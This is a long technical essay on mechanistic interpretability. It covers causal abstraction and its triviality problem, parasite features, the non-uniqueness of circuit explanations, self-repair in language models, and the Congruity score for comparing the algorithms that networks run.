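In the addition example, the proof uses the fact that there are only countably many inputs but uncountably many real numbers, so φ can give every input its own code numbers and write one into each slot. The slot for S then identifies the entire input (4, 5, 6), rather than just the subtotal 9. After the transplant, this slot has a code for (4, 5, 6) while the rest of the list has codes for (1, 2, 3). That combination never occurs in normal operation, so nothing restricts where φ⁻¹ sends it. The codes determine that the algorithm would output 12, so we can define φ⁻¹ to send the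 combination to unused activations from which the later layers output 12. The third assumption ensures that such activations exist, and there are too many to run out.

In this construction, it is the map that adds 9 and 3. The network only has to be capable of answering 12.

### Matches with random networks

Proving that such a map exists does not show that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained non-linear maps, using neural networks that can run in reverse, and tested them on inputs not used in training.

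They first tested a network with three layers of 16 neurons on comparing two pairs. With rotations, the accuracy for the algorithm with B₁ and B₂ fell considerably in the third layer. Researchers would normally treat this as a finding about where the network computes what. With non-linear maps, however, the accuracy was close to perfect in every layer, so the difference between layers disappeared. They then tried networks with random weights, which the theorem does not cover because these networks cannot do the task. The most flexible maps still gave over 80% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing.

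The second task, indirect object identification, is a standard test case for language models. After a text such as "Mary and John went to the bar. John gave the drink to", a competent model continues with "Mary". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named, and it answers with the other person. Here the giver is the second person, so transplanting the variable's value from a text in which the first person gives should change the answer to "John".

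Sutter and colleagues tested this on Pythia, a family of language models whose developers released snapshots from throughout training. They used four sizes, from 31 million to 410 million weights, and only the two largest learned the task. Yet a non-linear map matched the algorithm perfectly to the random, untrained version of every size. For the two smallest, the match was worse after training than before.

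The snapshots of the largest model show how much the map contributes. This model began to solve the task at around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map was nearly perfect from the start of training. Maps with one or two layers became perfect later. Linear maps came close only in the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's own performance. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the view that training gradually puts the variable where a simple map can find it, and that a linear map can detect when this has happened, but they say that they cannot justify this formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so even these may have been doing part of the task.

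Another experiment provides better evidence for linear maps, because the correct algorithm was known. The formulas "(P and Q) or (Q and R)" and "Q and (P or R)" are equivalent by the distributive law, but they correspond to two algorithms with different intermediate steps. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to hold the first algorithm's variables in its second layer, and another to hold the second algorithm's variables there. With linear maps, the algorithm each network had learned scored perfectly in that layer, while the other algorithm scored about 75% in the first network and 65% in the second. With non-linear maps, both algorithms scored almost perfectly. The design somewhat favoured linear maps, because the training had assigned the variables to particular neurons. The result doesn't show that linear maps would identify the right algorithm if a network had encoded it in some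 other way.

### Rocks and walls

The theorem revives Putnam and Searle's charge that claims about computation are trivial. In 1988, Putnam argued that an ordinary object such as a rock implements every finite automaton, a simple kind of abstract machine. A rock passes through a series of physical states, and if we pair each one in order with a state in the machine's run, the rock goes through the whole run. In 1992, Searle similarly argued that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules has the same structure as the program.

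In both cases, the program's computation is done in drawing up the pairing. David Chalmers and others replied that a system implements a program only if it would also have followed the program under different conditions. On their account, each component of the program's state needs its own part of the system, and these parts must affect one another as the program specifies. A pairing drawn up after the fact does not show what the rock would have done if one of its parts had been different.

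Causal abstraction builds this reply into its definition, since every interchange intervention tests what the network would do if an internal state were different. Geiger and colleagues therefore regard the theorem as a stronger triviality argument than the earlier ones, and think it plausibly applies to philosophers' other causal accounts too. The theorem is narrower in one respect, because it applies only to networks that already give the right outputs and so does not cover rocks.

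They accept the theorem but keep their definition, under which a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is an "abstraction-under-translation" of the system, relative to some class of permitted translations. They are inclined to allow any class, because they understand causal explanation as knowledge of how to change things. Even a contorted map specifies which change to the network will produce the effect that the algorithm predicts, and it lets someone set one variable without disturbing the rest. They suggest that the theorem's proof could serve as a recipe for controlling networks. The recipe is less useful than it sounds, because whoever builds the map must first work out what the algorithm would output after each transplant.

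Geiger and colleagues deny that every true claim of implementation explains something. They describe a circuit for comparing two pairs that has only two internal variables. D₁ records whether the first pair matches, and D₂ is the answer to the whole question, which the circuit computes from all four objects in one step. No part of the circuit checks the second pair by itself. However, D₁ and D₂ are equal exactly when the second pair matches, so a translation can define B₂ as "D₁ equals D₂", and the circuit then implements the algorithm with B₁ and B₂. Setting B₁ without changing B₂ requires overriding D₁ and also rewiring D₂. Many people would say that this circuit does not really use that algorithm. Geiger and colleagues attribute this intuition to our standards for good explanations, not to the meaning of "implements".

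By those standards, an explanation should predict what a system will do in new situations. If a child compares pairs of shapes and faces using the algorithm with B₁ and B₂, the child should also be able to compare a pair of arrows. This follows only if the arrows put the child's brain into the same "match" or "no match" state as the faces did. A map that is foreign to how the system works gives no reason to expect that. Geiger and colleagues therefore want explanations to use internal states that are "native" to the system, but they do not define "native". Allowing only linear maps is one candidate restriction, but they expect the right restriction to differ between brains and artificial networks, and between tasks. They also discuss restricting maps to "natural" states or to states that an independent theory counts as representations, but note that manipulation and control alone would not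 justify either restriction.

### Learnability and generalisation

Requiring researchers to find a map, rather than just show that one exists, would rule out some of the troublesome maps but not all. Geiger and colleagues write that the maps were strikingly difficult to find. That is true of one algorithm for comparing two pairs, which copies the first object into a variable and does everything else in a single step. Its IIA stayed near 50% even with non-linear maps. When Sutter and colleagues cut the training examples from 1.28 million to 1,000, the map could fit more than 99% of them, which suggests that it lacked the capacity to fit the full set. For the other algorithms, the maps could be learned and also worked on new inputs, including in random networks.

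Generalising to a different kind of input is a harder test. In the main experiment on indirect object identification, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues tested with entirely different names, even complex maps failed on the random 410-million-weight model. On the trained model, non-linear maps still scored perfectly and linear maps did fairly well. The map for the random model had apparently learned something about particular names, while the trained model processes different names in the same way, so one map works for all of them.

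This is the best evidence that generalisation can supply what the formal definition lacks, and it fits the argument about the child and the arrows. But the test with new names separated a model that can do the task from one that cannot, a difference already visible in the models' answers. Choosing between two algorithms for a network that solves the task is harder. In that case, the non-linear maps matched both sides of the distributive law on newly sampled inputs. A different kind of input might have separated the two algorithms, but researchers would have to choose that kind without help from the definition of causal abstraction.

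### Parasite features

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) showed in *Parasite Features* that even linear maps can find variables that a network does not use.

The first example is a thought experiment. A competent English model writes "is" after both "the man next to the counter" and "the woman next to the counter". Suppose we add a neuron whose activation is −1 for a man and +1 for a woman. It has no outgoing weights, so it cannot affect anything. The model also has a direction for grammatical number, where a negative value leads to "is" and a positive value leads to "are". Suppose both phrases have a value of −0.5 in this direction.

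A rotation by 45 degrees replaces these two coordinates with their sum and their difference, apart from scaling. For "man" the sum is −1.5 and the difference is −0.5, and for "woman" the sum is 0.5. Transplanting the sum from "woman" into "man" while keeping the difference for "man" sets the neuron to 0 and the number coordinate to 0.5. Because the number coordinate is now positive, the model writes "are". Transplanting the subject's gender has changed the verb, although nothing in the model connects the two.

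Sutter, Yao and colleagues call this a parasite feature. It needs one direction that separates the inputs into two classes and another that steers the output. A linear map can join them even if the model never does. They proved that an invertible linear map of this kind exists whenever the two directions are not parallel and

ε_gap / ε_spread > (ε_max + δ_steer) / 2δ_disc

On the left, ε_gap is the smallest distance between any input's activations and the steering threshold, and ε_spread is the largest spread within one class along the separating direction. On the right, ε_max is the furthest any activations extend along the steering direction, δ_steer is the steering threshold, and δ_disc is the smallest distance from either class to the boundary between them. Compact, well-separated classes make the condition easy to meet. They also proved a version for rotations, with stricter conditions.

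The experiments used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Each map rotates all the activations and then applies an invertible 2×2 matrix to the first two coordinates. On Pythia-1b, this was enough to make the subject's gender control the verb's number, and it worked much more consistently than rotation alone. But an algorithm in which gender controls number is not a plausible explanation of the model, because it contradicts the sentences the model ordinarily produces.

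The second experiment is more worrying because it concerns a hypothesis that researchers had taken seriously. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens. Llama-3.1-8B gets more than 99% of such sums right, and a benchmark for interpretability methods had included the hypothesis that the model uses a carry variable. If so, transplanting the variable's value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable, but the slightly more flexible maps found one with the predicted effect.

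To interpret the map, Sutter, Yao and colleagues moved the model's activations to different points in the two-dimensional space and recorded the answers. One diagonal separated sums with a carry from sums without. Moving along the other diagonal raised or lowered the answer by 10. Ordinary sums of both kinds lay in a region where the answer did not change, so their difference along the first diagonal did not affect it. For comparison, they examined grammatical number, which does control the verb's form. Singular and plural sentences lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs, respectively.

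When they then deleted both dimensions, Llama still got 98.8% of the sums right, compared with 99.1% for the intact model and an average of 99.12% after deleting two random dimensions. The model hardly needs this part of its activations for addition, though models can sometimes compensate for deleted parts. The same maps could also use the presence of a carry to change the answer by amounts other than 10, which no theory of carrying predicts.

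There is no formal test for whether a feature is parasitic. The definition requires the two directions to be "causally independent" in the model, a phrase that Sutter, Yao and colleagues acknowledge they use informally. One sign of independence is that the directions concern unrelated concepts, such as a subject's gender and a verb's number, but a researcher has to know already that the concepts are unrelated.

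### Blocks of coordinates

Two maps can also differ only in unimportant ways. If a variable occupies a slot with several coordinates, rotating or stretching them within the slot doesn't change the effect of transplanting the whole slot. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) start from an algorithm that matches a network, with each variable computed from its own block of coordinates, and work out exactly which ways of rewriting the coordinates are guaranteed to preserve every such match.

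The answer is any invertible change within each block, followed by any reordering of the coordinates, as long as one keeps track of where each block went. They proved that no larger class of changes has this guarantee. Suppose two coordinates x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, carry separate variables, and we replace them with y₁, which records whether they differ, and y₂, which equals x₂. This loses no information, but setting x₁ to 0 now means overwriting y₁ with the current value of y₂ instead of a fixed value, and finding x₁ requires both y₁ and y₂. The translation of the circuit with D₁ and D₂ mixes its variables in the same way, which is why setting B₁ there involved rewiring.

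Zaghw and colleagues illustrated the positive half of their result with small networks that compress and reconstruct artificial data. They trained a reference network and ten others, kept the four that reconstructed the data accurately, and transferred edits of whole blocks from the reference network to these four. The edited outputs had normalised errors of at most 0.012, compared with about 0.008 for reconstructing unedited data. A claim about a block can therefore carry over between networks whose internal coordinates differ, at least when the networks' design matches the process that generated the data.

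The theorem could provide a strict rule that alignment maps may change the network's own coordinates only within blocks, so that setting a variable always means overwriting a fixed group of coordinates. This rule excludes the translation of the D₁ and D₂ circuit. But if the network's own coordinates are its neurons, the rule also excludes rotations that mix neurons from different blocks, which are the reason for using distributed alignment search. If the coordinates are something else, a researcher needs another argument for choosing them. Zaghw and colleagues assume that the blocks and the match with the algorithm are given, so their result identifies which descriptions are equivalent to a correct one but does not help researchers find a correct one.

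### Which restrictions have a reason behind them

To count as a translation, an alignment map has to be invertible, so that it doesn't discard or merge activations, and it has to respect the order of the layers, so that no variable depends on one that the network computes later. Both restrictions are well motivated but far too weak, since the maps in the triviality theorem satisfy them.

The design of networks supports restricting the maps to linear ones, because each layer reads its inputs through weighted sums. Restricting them further to rotations has less support. The next layer's weights could absorb almost any invertible linear change, so the computation gives little reason to prefer changes that preserve lengths and angles. Parasite features are a reason to use rotations as a precaution when searching, since rotations are harder to abuse, but this does not show that networks store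 variables that way.

Researchers have to stipulate any limit on the map's complexity, because nothing about a language model implies that a one-layer map finds variables already in the model while an eight-layer map creates them. Sutter, Minder and colleagues point out that researchers had the same dispute about probes, which are classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations. A sufficiently powerful probe can memorise the answers instead of finding them in the network. Researchers proposed remedies such as checking how well the same probe could learn arbitrary labels and reporting accuracy at each level of complexity, but they never settled on one. Reporting the full range is at least more informative than reporting a single score, because finding a variable is a much weaker result if only the most complex maps can do it.

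Requiring the map to generalise to new inputs makes sense if the purpose is to predict behaviour, but the researcher still has to choose those inputs. It is best to choose them before fitting the map, because otherwise inputs on which the map fails can be dropped from the task unnoticed.

The restriction with the clearest basis, which the formal definition omits, is that the network itself must use the direction identified with the variable. A claim that a network implements an algorithm is about what the network does without intervention, but a high IIA shows only that someone can change the output by intervening on that direction. Deleting the direction, as in the carry experiment, provides some evidence that the network uses it. Tracing which weights write the variable and which weights read it would provide more. In Llama's case, these are the weights that turn the units digits into a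 carry and those that use the carry to set the tens digit. Sutter, Yao and colleagues leave open the possibility that the model has a genuine carry variable, perhaps in a non-linear form that their maps could not find.

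## When several algorithms fit one network, and when two networks share one

With flexible enough alignment maps, a network that solves a task matches every algorithm for it. Stricter tests might rule out all but one algorithm, and researchers can check whether they do in networks small enough to try every explanation. Conversely, someone might claim that two networks with different internals run the same algorithm. A recent method tests such claims without identifying the algorithm.

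### Every explanation of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks to compute exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. Each network had two inputs, two layers of three neurons each, and one output. The candidate explanations were combinations of logic gates such as AND (both inputs are on), OR (at least one is on), NAND (not both) and NOR (neither).

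Méloux and colleagues tried two strategies that researchers use on larger networks. In "where-then-what", researchers find a circuit and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit as if it were the whole network, and called it perfect if it still gave all the right answers. They then interpreted each neuron in a perfect circuit as a gate by choosing a threshold, counting activations above it as true, and checking that the neuron's truth value always followed from those of the neurons feeding into it.

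The "what-then-where" approach starts from an algorithm, as in causal abstraction. The search for the algorithm's intermediate results covered all possible groups of neurons, and kept the assignments of results to groups that scored perfectly under interchange interventions.

One network had 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total. The other strategy was used to test only two algorithms on this network. Both fitted, and there were 159 perfect ways of locating them in the network.

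### Where the extra explanations come from

A network with hand-chosen weights shows how this can happen. Let A and B be 0 or 1, and let the first layer have two neurons, p = A + B and q = 2 − A − B. Later neurons compare p and q and output 1 − |p − q|/2.

| A, B | p | q | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

If we count activations above 0.5 as true, p is OR and q is NAND, and the output is true when both are. If we count only activations above 1.5 as true, p is AND and q is NOR, and the output is true when neither is. Both interpretations are right for every input.

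An interchange intervention does not decide between them. Suppose only B is on, and we set p to 2, its value when both inputs are on. The output should stay at 1 if p is OR, which was already true, and fall to 0 if p is AND, which has just become true. The network outputs 0.5, which matches neither prediction.

We can also describe how the gates combine in more than one way. If p computes OR and q computes NAND, we could say that the network outputs 1 when p and q are both 1, or that it outputs 1 when they are equal. These rules differ only when p and q are both 0, which no input produces. This time an intervention helps. We turn both inputs on, which makes q 0, and replace p with the value it has when both inputs are off, which is also 0. The network then outputs 1, so the second rule describes it better.

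Both kinds of freedom account for the 24 interpretations that Méloux and colleagues list for one circuit in a second XOR network of the same size. This network had 59 perfect circuits and 114,230 interpretations. The circuit's first neuron is a NAND if the threshold is set at −0.003 and a NOR if it is set at 0.321. The 24 interpretations consist of six ways of placing the thresholds, each with four versions that differ only for combinations of truth values that never occur in normal operation.

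They also tested 56 algorithms on this second network, and four had perfect scores. These four form two pairs, and the members of each pair become identical if we swap "true" and "false" in the intermediate steps. One pair combines OR with NAND. The other does the same and then checks the answer against OR again, which doesn't change the result. The totals are therefore higher than the number of really different algorithms that fit, although each of the four fitted in at least two places.

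The best short description of the hand-made network is that p counts the inputs that are on. No logic gate can express this, because p has three possible values and a gate's output has only two. So several algorithms fit the network partly because every explanation is required to use only true and false.

The number of explanations still grew with the size of the network. When Méloux and colleagues widened the layers from two neurons to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 with where-then-what, and from 8 to 3,700 with what-then-where. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect assignment of neurons to an algorithm, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained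 3,209 perfect circuits.

### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Several explanations of a network can be compatible if they serve different purposes or describe it at different levels. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible only if they have the same purpose and simplify in the same way, but name different algorithms or locate the same algorithm in different places in the network.

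Méloux and colleagues' pragmatic answer is that even incompatible explanations may be acceptable if they let people predict and control what a network does. They cite a dispute over distributed alignment search. In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues warned that the method can work through normally dormant pathways and so misrepresent the mechanism. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that the resulting explanations were still useful for prediction and manipulation. Méloux and colleagues consider the dispute resolved once each side says what it wants an explanation for.

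The pragmatic answer is sound as long as the rival explanations agree about what one wants to predict. The two interpretations of the hand-made network agree on all four inputs but not on what happens when someone changes p. A user who only needs the outputs can pick either, but an engineer who plans to edit p needs the counting description. An explanation that has to get more predictions right will have fewer rivals.

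Méloux and colleagues accept that non-uniqueness is a problem if the purpose is understanding. In their experiments, choosing the explanation with the fewest parts did not narrow the candidates to one, and they doubt that an explanation should be rejected for having one more neuron than an entirely different one. They suggest requiring explanations to cover all of a network's states, with a justification for anything left out, or to pass several kinds of test. They also allow that uniqueness may be unattainable. Classical mechanics, for example, has Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations, which posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions.

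The wording of a token translation matters. "This network contains a circuit that computes OR and NAND" can be true alongside a similar statement about AND and NOR. But "This is the algorithm the network uses" implies that the network uses no rival algorithm, and a perfect score on one of these tests does not justify that claim.

### Many circuits in language models

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can search for circuits repeatedly and compare the results. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, did this for a copying task in which the model should continue a text such as "A B C D … A B C" with D. They drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and added a mixed control. For each of these five conditions, they ran a standard search, which deletes the connections with the least effect, three times in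 each of five Pythia models. This produced 75 circuits.

The circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, which researchers would normally take as evidence of different mechanisms. But connections found with one frequency band also helped with the others, and in all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most bands were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check that their tests could detect different mechanisms, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the text after one cue and answer from memory after another, and the tests detected two mechanisms in those models.

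They conclude that the search picks one of many interchangeable sets of connections. If two connections do the same job, the search can delete either, and a small change in the inputs can change which one it deletes. On this account, much of the variety among circuits comes from the search, and each circuit shows part of the same mechanism.

That conclusion may not carry over to other tasks. The alternative circuits in *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) were not functionally interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of certain groups of neurons in three families of language models. Alternative groups were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. It also found that two ways of disabling neurons, setting them to zero and giving them values from other inputs, gave completely conflicting results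 for the same neurons.

### When other layers make up for a deletion

Self-repair is another possible sign of several realisations in one network. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied Chinchilla 7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, on 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They ablated one layer at a time by replacing the layer's output with its output for a different prompt.

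They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's answer. The total effect is how far that logit falls when they ablate the layer. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. It should have been at least as large, since ablating a layer can also disrupt later layers that depend on its output.

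Later layers were compensating for the ablation. In the examples McGrath and colleagues show, attention layer 20 contributed more after they ablated an earlier attention layer, and late layers of neurons, which normally push down the leading answer's logit, pushed it down less. In the middle of the model, these changes made up for about 70% of the drop caused by ablation. Earlier researchers had suspected that such compensation came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches parts off, but this model's developers had not used it.

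McGrath and colleagues illustrate self-repair with a simple formula. An output y is the sum of one part x, which normally equals the input u, and a second part f:

y = x + f, where f = 0 if x = u, and f = u otherwise

The second part does nothing while x is intact and takes over when anyone changes x. This looks like multiple realisation inside a single network. On this argument, if either of two routes can produce a behaviour, no particular part is responsible for it, and researchers cannot learn which parts matter by deleting them. Self-repair would then limit causal analysis itself, probably more so in larger networks, which have room for more routes.

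This argument works only if the compensating parts take over the missing job, and often they don't. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single attention heads in several model families on ordinary text. Repair was incomplete on average, varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes overshot. Perhaps 30% of it came from normalisation, a step that divides the activations by their overall size. Ablating a head usually reduces that size, so dividing by it leaves everything else larger.

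Another part of the repair came from neurons that oppose earlier components. Suppose a head adds 1 to the logit of the right answer, and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. If we ablate the head, the neuron stops subtracting, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. This looks like a repair of 0.7, although no other component has taken over the head's function.

A deletion cannot show whether a component switches on in an emergency or always responds in proportion to an earlier signal. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, therefore varied the signal by degrees. They asked four language models whether statements were true, using pairs of statements that differed in one detail. In each model, one or two core neurons carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the answer. The researchers set these neurons to their normal value (λ = 1), to the midpoint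 between the true and the false statement (λ = 0), to the value for the opposite statement (λ = −1), and to values in between. The contribution of a later component r to the right answer was close to a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the component contributes without the core signal, and γ is its response to that signal. Suppose own is 0 and γ is −2. In the intact model, the component reduces the right answer's lead by 2. It contributes nothing when the core signal is removed and adds 2 when the signal is reversed. The component opposes the core neurons throughout, even though this pattern looks like a rescue. A backup that switched on only when the core neurons failed would instead give a flat line followed by a rise.

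Of the 81 later components that the core neurons could affect, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three settings also predicted the contributions at intermediate settings well. The size of γ correlated with how closely the weights of the two components matched (rank correlation 0.73), so these responses can partly be predicted from the intact weights. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair happens because later components that already opposed the core neurons stop opposing them. Their evidence is good for the components they tested, but they chose those components because they write words about truth or falsity, and the linear relationship holds only within the normal range of the core signal.

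The strongest candidates for real backups are in GPT-2 small. Three of its heads, the name movers, copy the right name to the output in indirect object identification, and researchers have documented eight backups for them. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested whether ranking the other heads by importance would put these backups on top. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone scored 0.60, where 0.5 is a random ranking and 1 puts all the backups on top. Ranking them by how much their importance grew once the name movers were removed scored 0.94.

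Rushing and Nanda report that such heads also copy names in other texts, and that they begin to do so when given the activations that the name movers receive. They can evidently do the same job in the same way, by copying a name, so they are spares rather than a different realisation. Ahmad and colleagues also found that seven of the ten heads they could reach in this circuit each followed a straight line with a negative slope, so even here the compensation may not involve a switch.

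Self-repair therefore gives little support to the claim that a network realises one behaviour in several ways. A model that recovers only 70% of the loss would probably fail Polger and Shapiro's test, as the ferrets with rerouted vision did. Researchers also discovered the compensation, and the counterweights behind some of it, through causal interventions. Self-repair does undermine the habit of judging a part's importance from a single deletion. Rushing and Nanda add that circuit analysis can tolerate some error in these judgments, since it only has to separate important parts from unimportant ones, and a few parts usually matter far more than the rest.

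McGrath and colleagues ask whether the responsible component is the one that acts in the intact network or the ones that compensate for its loss. If the claim is about how the network normally produces an answer, the responsible component is the one that acts in the intact network. Anyone who wants to remove a behaviour by deleting parts also needs to know which components compensate.

### Comparing networks without interpreting them

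To find out whether two networks run the same algorithm, one could interpret both and compare the results, but then the choice among rival interpretations arises twice. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, skip the interpretations. They count two algorithms as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They can't list every such network, so they estimate equivalence from samples, using a score called Congruity:

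1. Take two networks, and make variants of each that should still run its algorithm.
2. Run the networks and variants on the same inputs and record their activations.
3. Measure how far apart two sets of activations are, by how badly the best linear map from one to the other fits.
4. Check whether a variant of the first network is at least as close to another variant of the first as it is to a variant of the second. Score 1 if it is and 0 if not.
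5. Do the same with the two networks' roles reversed.
6. Repeat n times, add up the scores to get s, and compute 1 − |s/n − 1|.

If the two sets of variants are thoroughly mixed, each check is like a coin toss, so s/n and Congruity are both about 1. If every variant is closest to another from its own set, s/n is 2 and Congruity is 0.

A Congruity score of 1 does not prove that the two sets are the same. Suppose the variants of one algorithm are clustered at the centre of a sphere and those of the other are spread over its surface. A variant at the centre is always closer to another variant at the centre than to one on the surface. In a high-dimensional space, a variant on the surface is also nearly always closer to the centre than to another point on the surface. One check then gives 1 and the other 0, so Congruity is close to 1 even though no network belongs to both sets.

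Sun and Toneva first applied Congruity to a case where they knew the answer. The task was to check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They hand-coded six algorithms for this as transformers. Four sort the list first. One of these four then checks that odd and even numbers alternate, which also works for shorter lists. For example, 3, 1, 2 becomes 1, 2, 3 and passes, while 1, 2, 2 fails. The other two algorithms look for duplicates by counting or comparing. One of them replaces each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list, then checks whether any result repeats. This turns 3, 1, 2 into 2, 0, 1, which has no repeats, and 1, 2, 2 into 0, 1, 1, which repeats 1.

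For each algorithm, they trained 100 variants with two to six layers and widely varying widths, requiring each variant to respond to interventions as the hand-coded version did. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate. Congruity was high between variants of the same algorithm, but averaged 0.43 among the four sorting methods and 0.01 between sorting and counting.

The score therefore separates the six algorithms and also shows that the sorting methods resemble one another. This is useful if sameness is a matter of degree, but it does not settle how high two networks must score to count as running the same algorithm. The variants were also easier to compare than independently trained networks would be, because their training forced them to share intermediate steps.

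### GPT-2 and Pythia

The next test used indirect object identification, for which earlier researchers had found one circuit in GPT-2 small and medium and a different one in the Pythia models. Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each model and compared activations on 200 sentences. Average Congruity was 0.13 between the two families, and 0.73 and 0.92 within them. If such scores are reliable, researchers could interpret a small Pythia model and apply the result to one with 2.8 billion weights.

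Two pairs do not fit this pattern. Pythia-160M scored unexpectedly high with GPT-2 medium, and Pythia-410M with GPT-2 small. Sun and Toneva don't know why, but suggest the heads that copy names may be similar in these models.

Besides their circuits, the families also differ in their training text and their design. Pythia runs the attention heads and neurons of each layer in parallel, while GPT-2 runs them in sequence. A low score between families could reflect any of these differences. In the sorting and counting experiment, the design varied within each algorithm, so design alone could not explain the result, but in the language models design and algorithm changed together. A better test would use two models of the same design that solve the task in different ways.

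In a third experiment, Sun and Toneva compared how GPT-2 predicts the next token with how it identifies parts of speech. Congruity was 0.48 over all tokens. As they had expected, it was higher for full stops and closing brackets, which depend more on grammar than on meaning. But 0.48 for two such different tasks is higher than the 0.43 among four ways of sorting a list, so scores from different experiments do not seem comparable.

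### Why sameness needs a level

Sun and Toneva define an interpretation relative to a fixed set of variables, and prove that this is necessary. Without a fixed level of description, "same algorithm" would mean only "same outputs". If two networks only had to match at some level, any two with the same outputs would qualify, because at the coarsest level an algorithm consists of an input and an output. Requiring both to be simplified descriptions of some more detailed network doesn't help either, because one can always build a network that runs the two side by side and averages their outputs, and each of the two is then a correct simplified description of it. A Clock and a Pizza would pass this test, as would a sorting method and a counting method.

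Once the level is fixed, they define the distance between two algorithms, D, as the furthest that any implementation of one lies from the nearest implementation of the other. The spread of an algorithm, κ, is the greatest distance between two of its own implementations. If r is the distance between the activations of two networks that run these algorithms, then

(r − slack)/(L + 1) ≤ D ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + r + slack

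where the slack terms cover approximation errors and differences in output, and L limits how much a small change in a circuit can alter the activations. If the activations are far apart, the left side shows that the algorithms differ. If they are close, the right side shows that the algorithms are similar only when κ₁ and κ₂ are small. The spread κ is in effect a measure of multiple realisation. Similar activations are therefore good evidence of a shared algorithm only if that algorithm has few very different forms.

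### How much of the range the variants cover

The result thus depends on how well the variants represent all the networks that could run an algorithm. For the sorting and counting methods, the variants differed in design and in weights. For the language models, Sun and Toneva altered only heads outside the known circuit, replacing their outputs with those they would have produced if the names in the sentence were swapped. All ten variants of a model therefore kept the same circuit with the same weights. They could not include a network that runs the algorithm with different heads or carries out its steps in other layers.

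The Congruity score also depends on the size of these alterations. If they were tiny, every variant would be closer to its original than to any other model, so Congruity would be near 0 even for two models with the same algorithm. Larger alterations make one model's variants differ more from each other and can raise the score. Sun and Toneva acknowledge that the choice of alterations determines the level at which Congruity compares algorithms, and that researchers have studied this choice very little.

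They also calculate how many variants one needs. Imagine covering all the implementations of an algorithm with C small regions, and let p be the chance that a random variant falls in the least likely region. To estimate the spread κ to within the width of a region, with a probability of error below δ, it is enough to draw

m ≥ (ln C − ln δ)/p

variants. With 1,000 equally likely regions and a 5% chance of error, this comes to about 9,900. If the method of making variants can never reach some region, p is zero and the formula gives no guarantee for any number of them. That is the situation when all the variants share one circuit.

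The method also assumes that heads outside the circuit play no part in the algorithm. In GPT-2 small, the backup heads look unimportant until the name mover heads are removed, so a researcher who tested heads only by deleting them one at a time could alter heads that matter.

Other evidence suggests that the real range is wide. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) compared language models with about a billion weights and found that different families produce the same capability through different mechanisms. It likens looking for "the circuit" for a capability to looking for "the protein for vision", which differs between vertebrates, cephalopods and arthropods. If model families do differ in this way, Kim's proposal to translate one family at a time suits them better than a single translation for all. The high Congruity within the GPT-2 and Pythia families is consistent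 with this, but it can't show how far either family extends.

Researchers could obtain more varied implementations by training new networks, as Sun and Toneva did for sorting and counting. But to make those networks use the same algorithm, Sun and Toneva trained them to match a hand-coded version of it. Doing this for a language model would require someone to work out the algorithm first, which Congruity is meant to make unnecessary.

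## A maze-solving network: goals as predictions of behaviour and as editable parts

Although someone has to look inside a network to find out whether it adds by rotation, people usually judge whether a mouse wants cheese just by watching it. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, defended this way of attributing mental states, and most behavioural definitions of a goal go back to his argument.

Dennett distinguished three ways to predict what an object will do. From the physical stance, we work out what the object is made of and apply the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that it works as its designer intended, which lets us predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, we treat the object as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world, and what it ought to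 want, and then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

For Dennett, a system is a believer in the fullest sense if the third strategy yields many reliable predictions of its behaviour. He applied the strategy to people, clams and chess computers, and more modestly to thermostats. No part of the system has to correspond to a particular belief or desire, so two systems with nothing in common internally can share a goal. This reading of goals is therefore compatible with multiple realisation, but it does not provide a statement about weights.

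### A score for a mouse

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a numerical measure. It defines a system as goal-directed towards an outcome to the extent that we can predict its actions by assuming it is optimising for that outcome.

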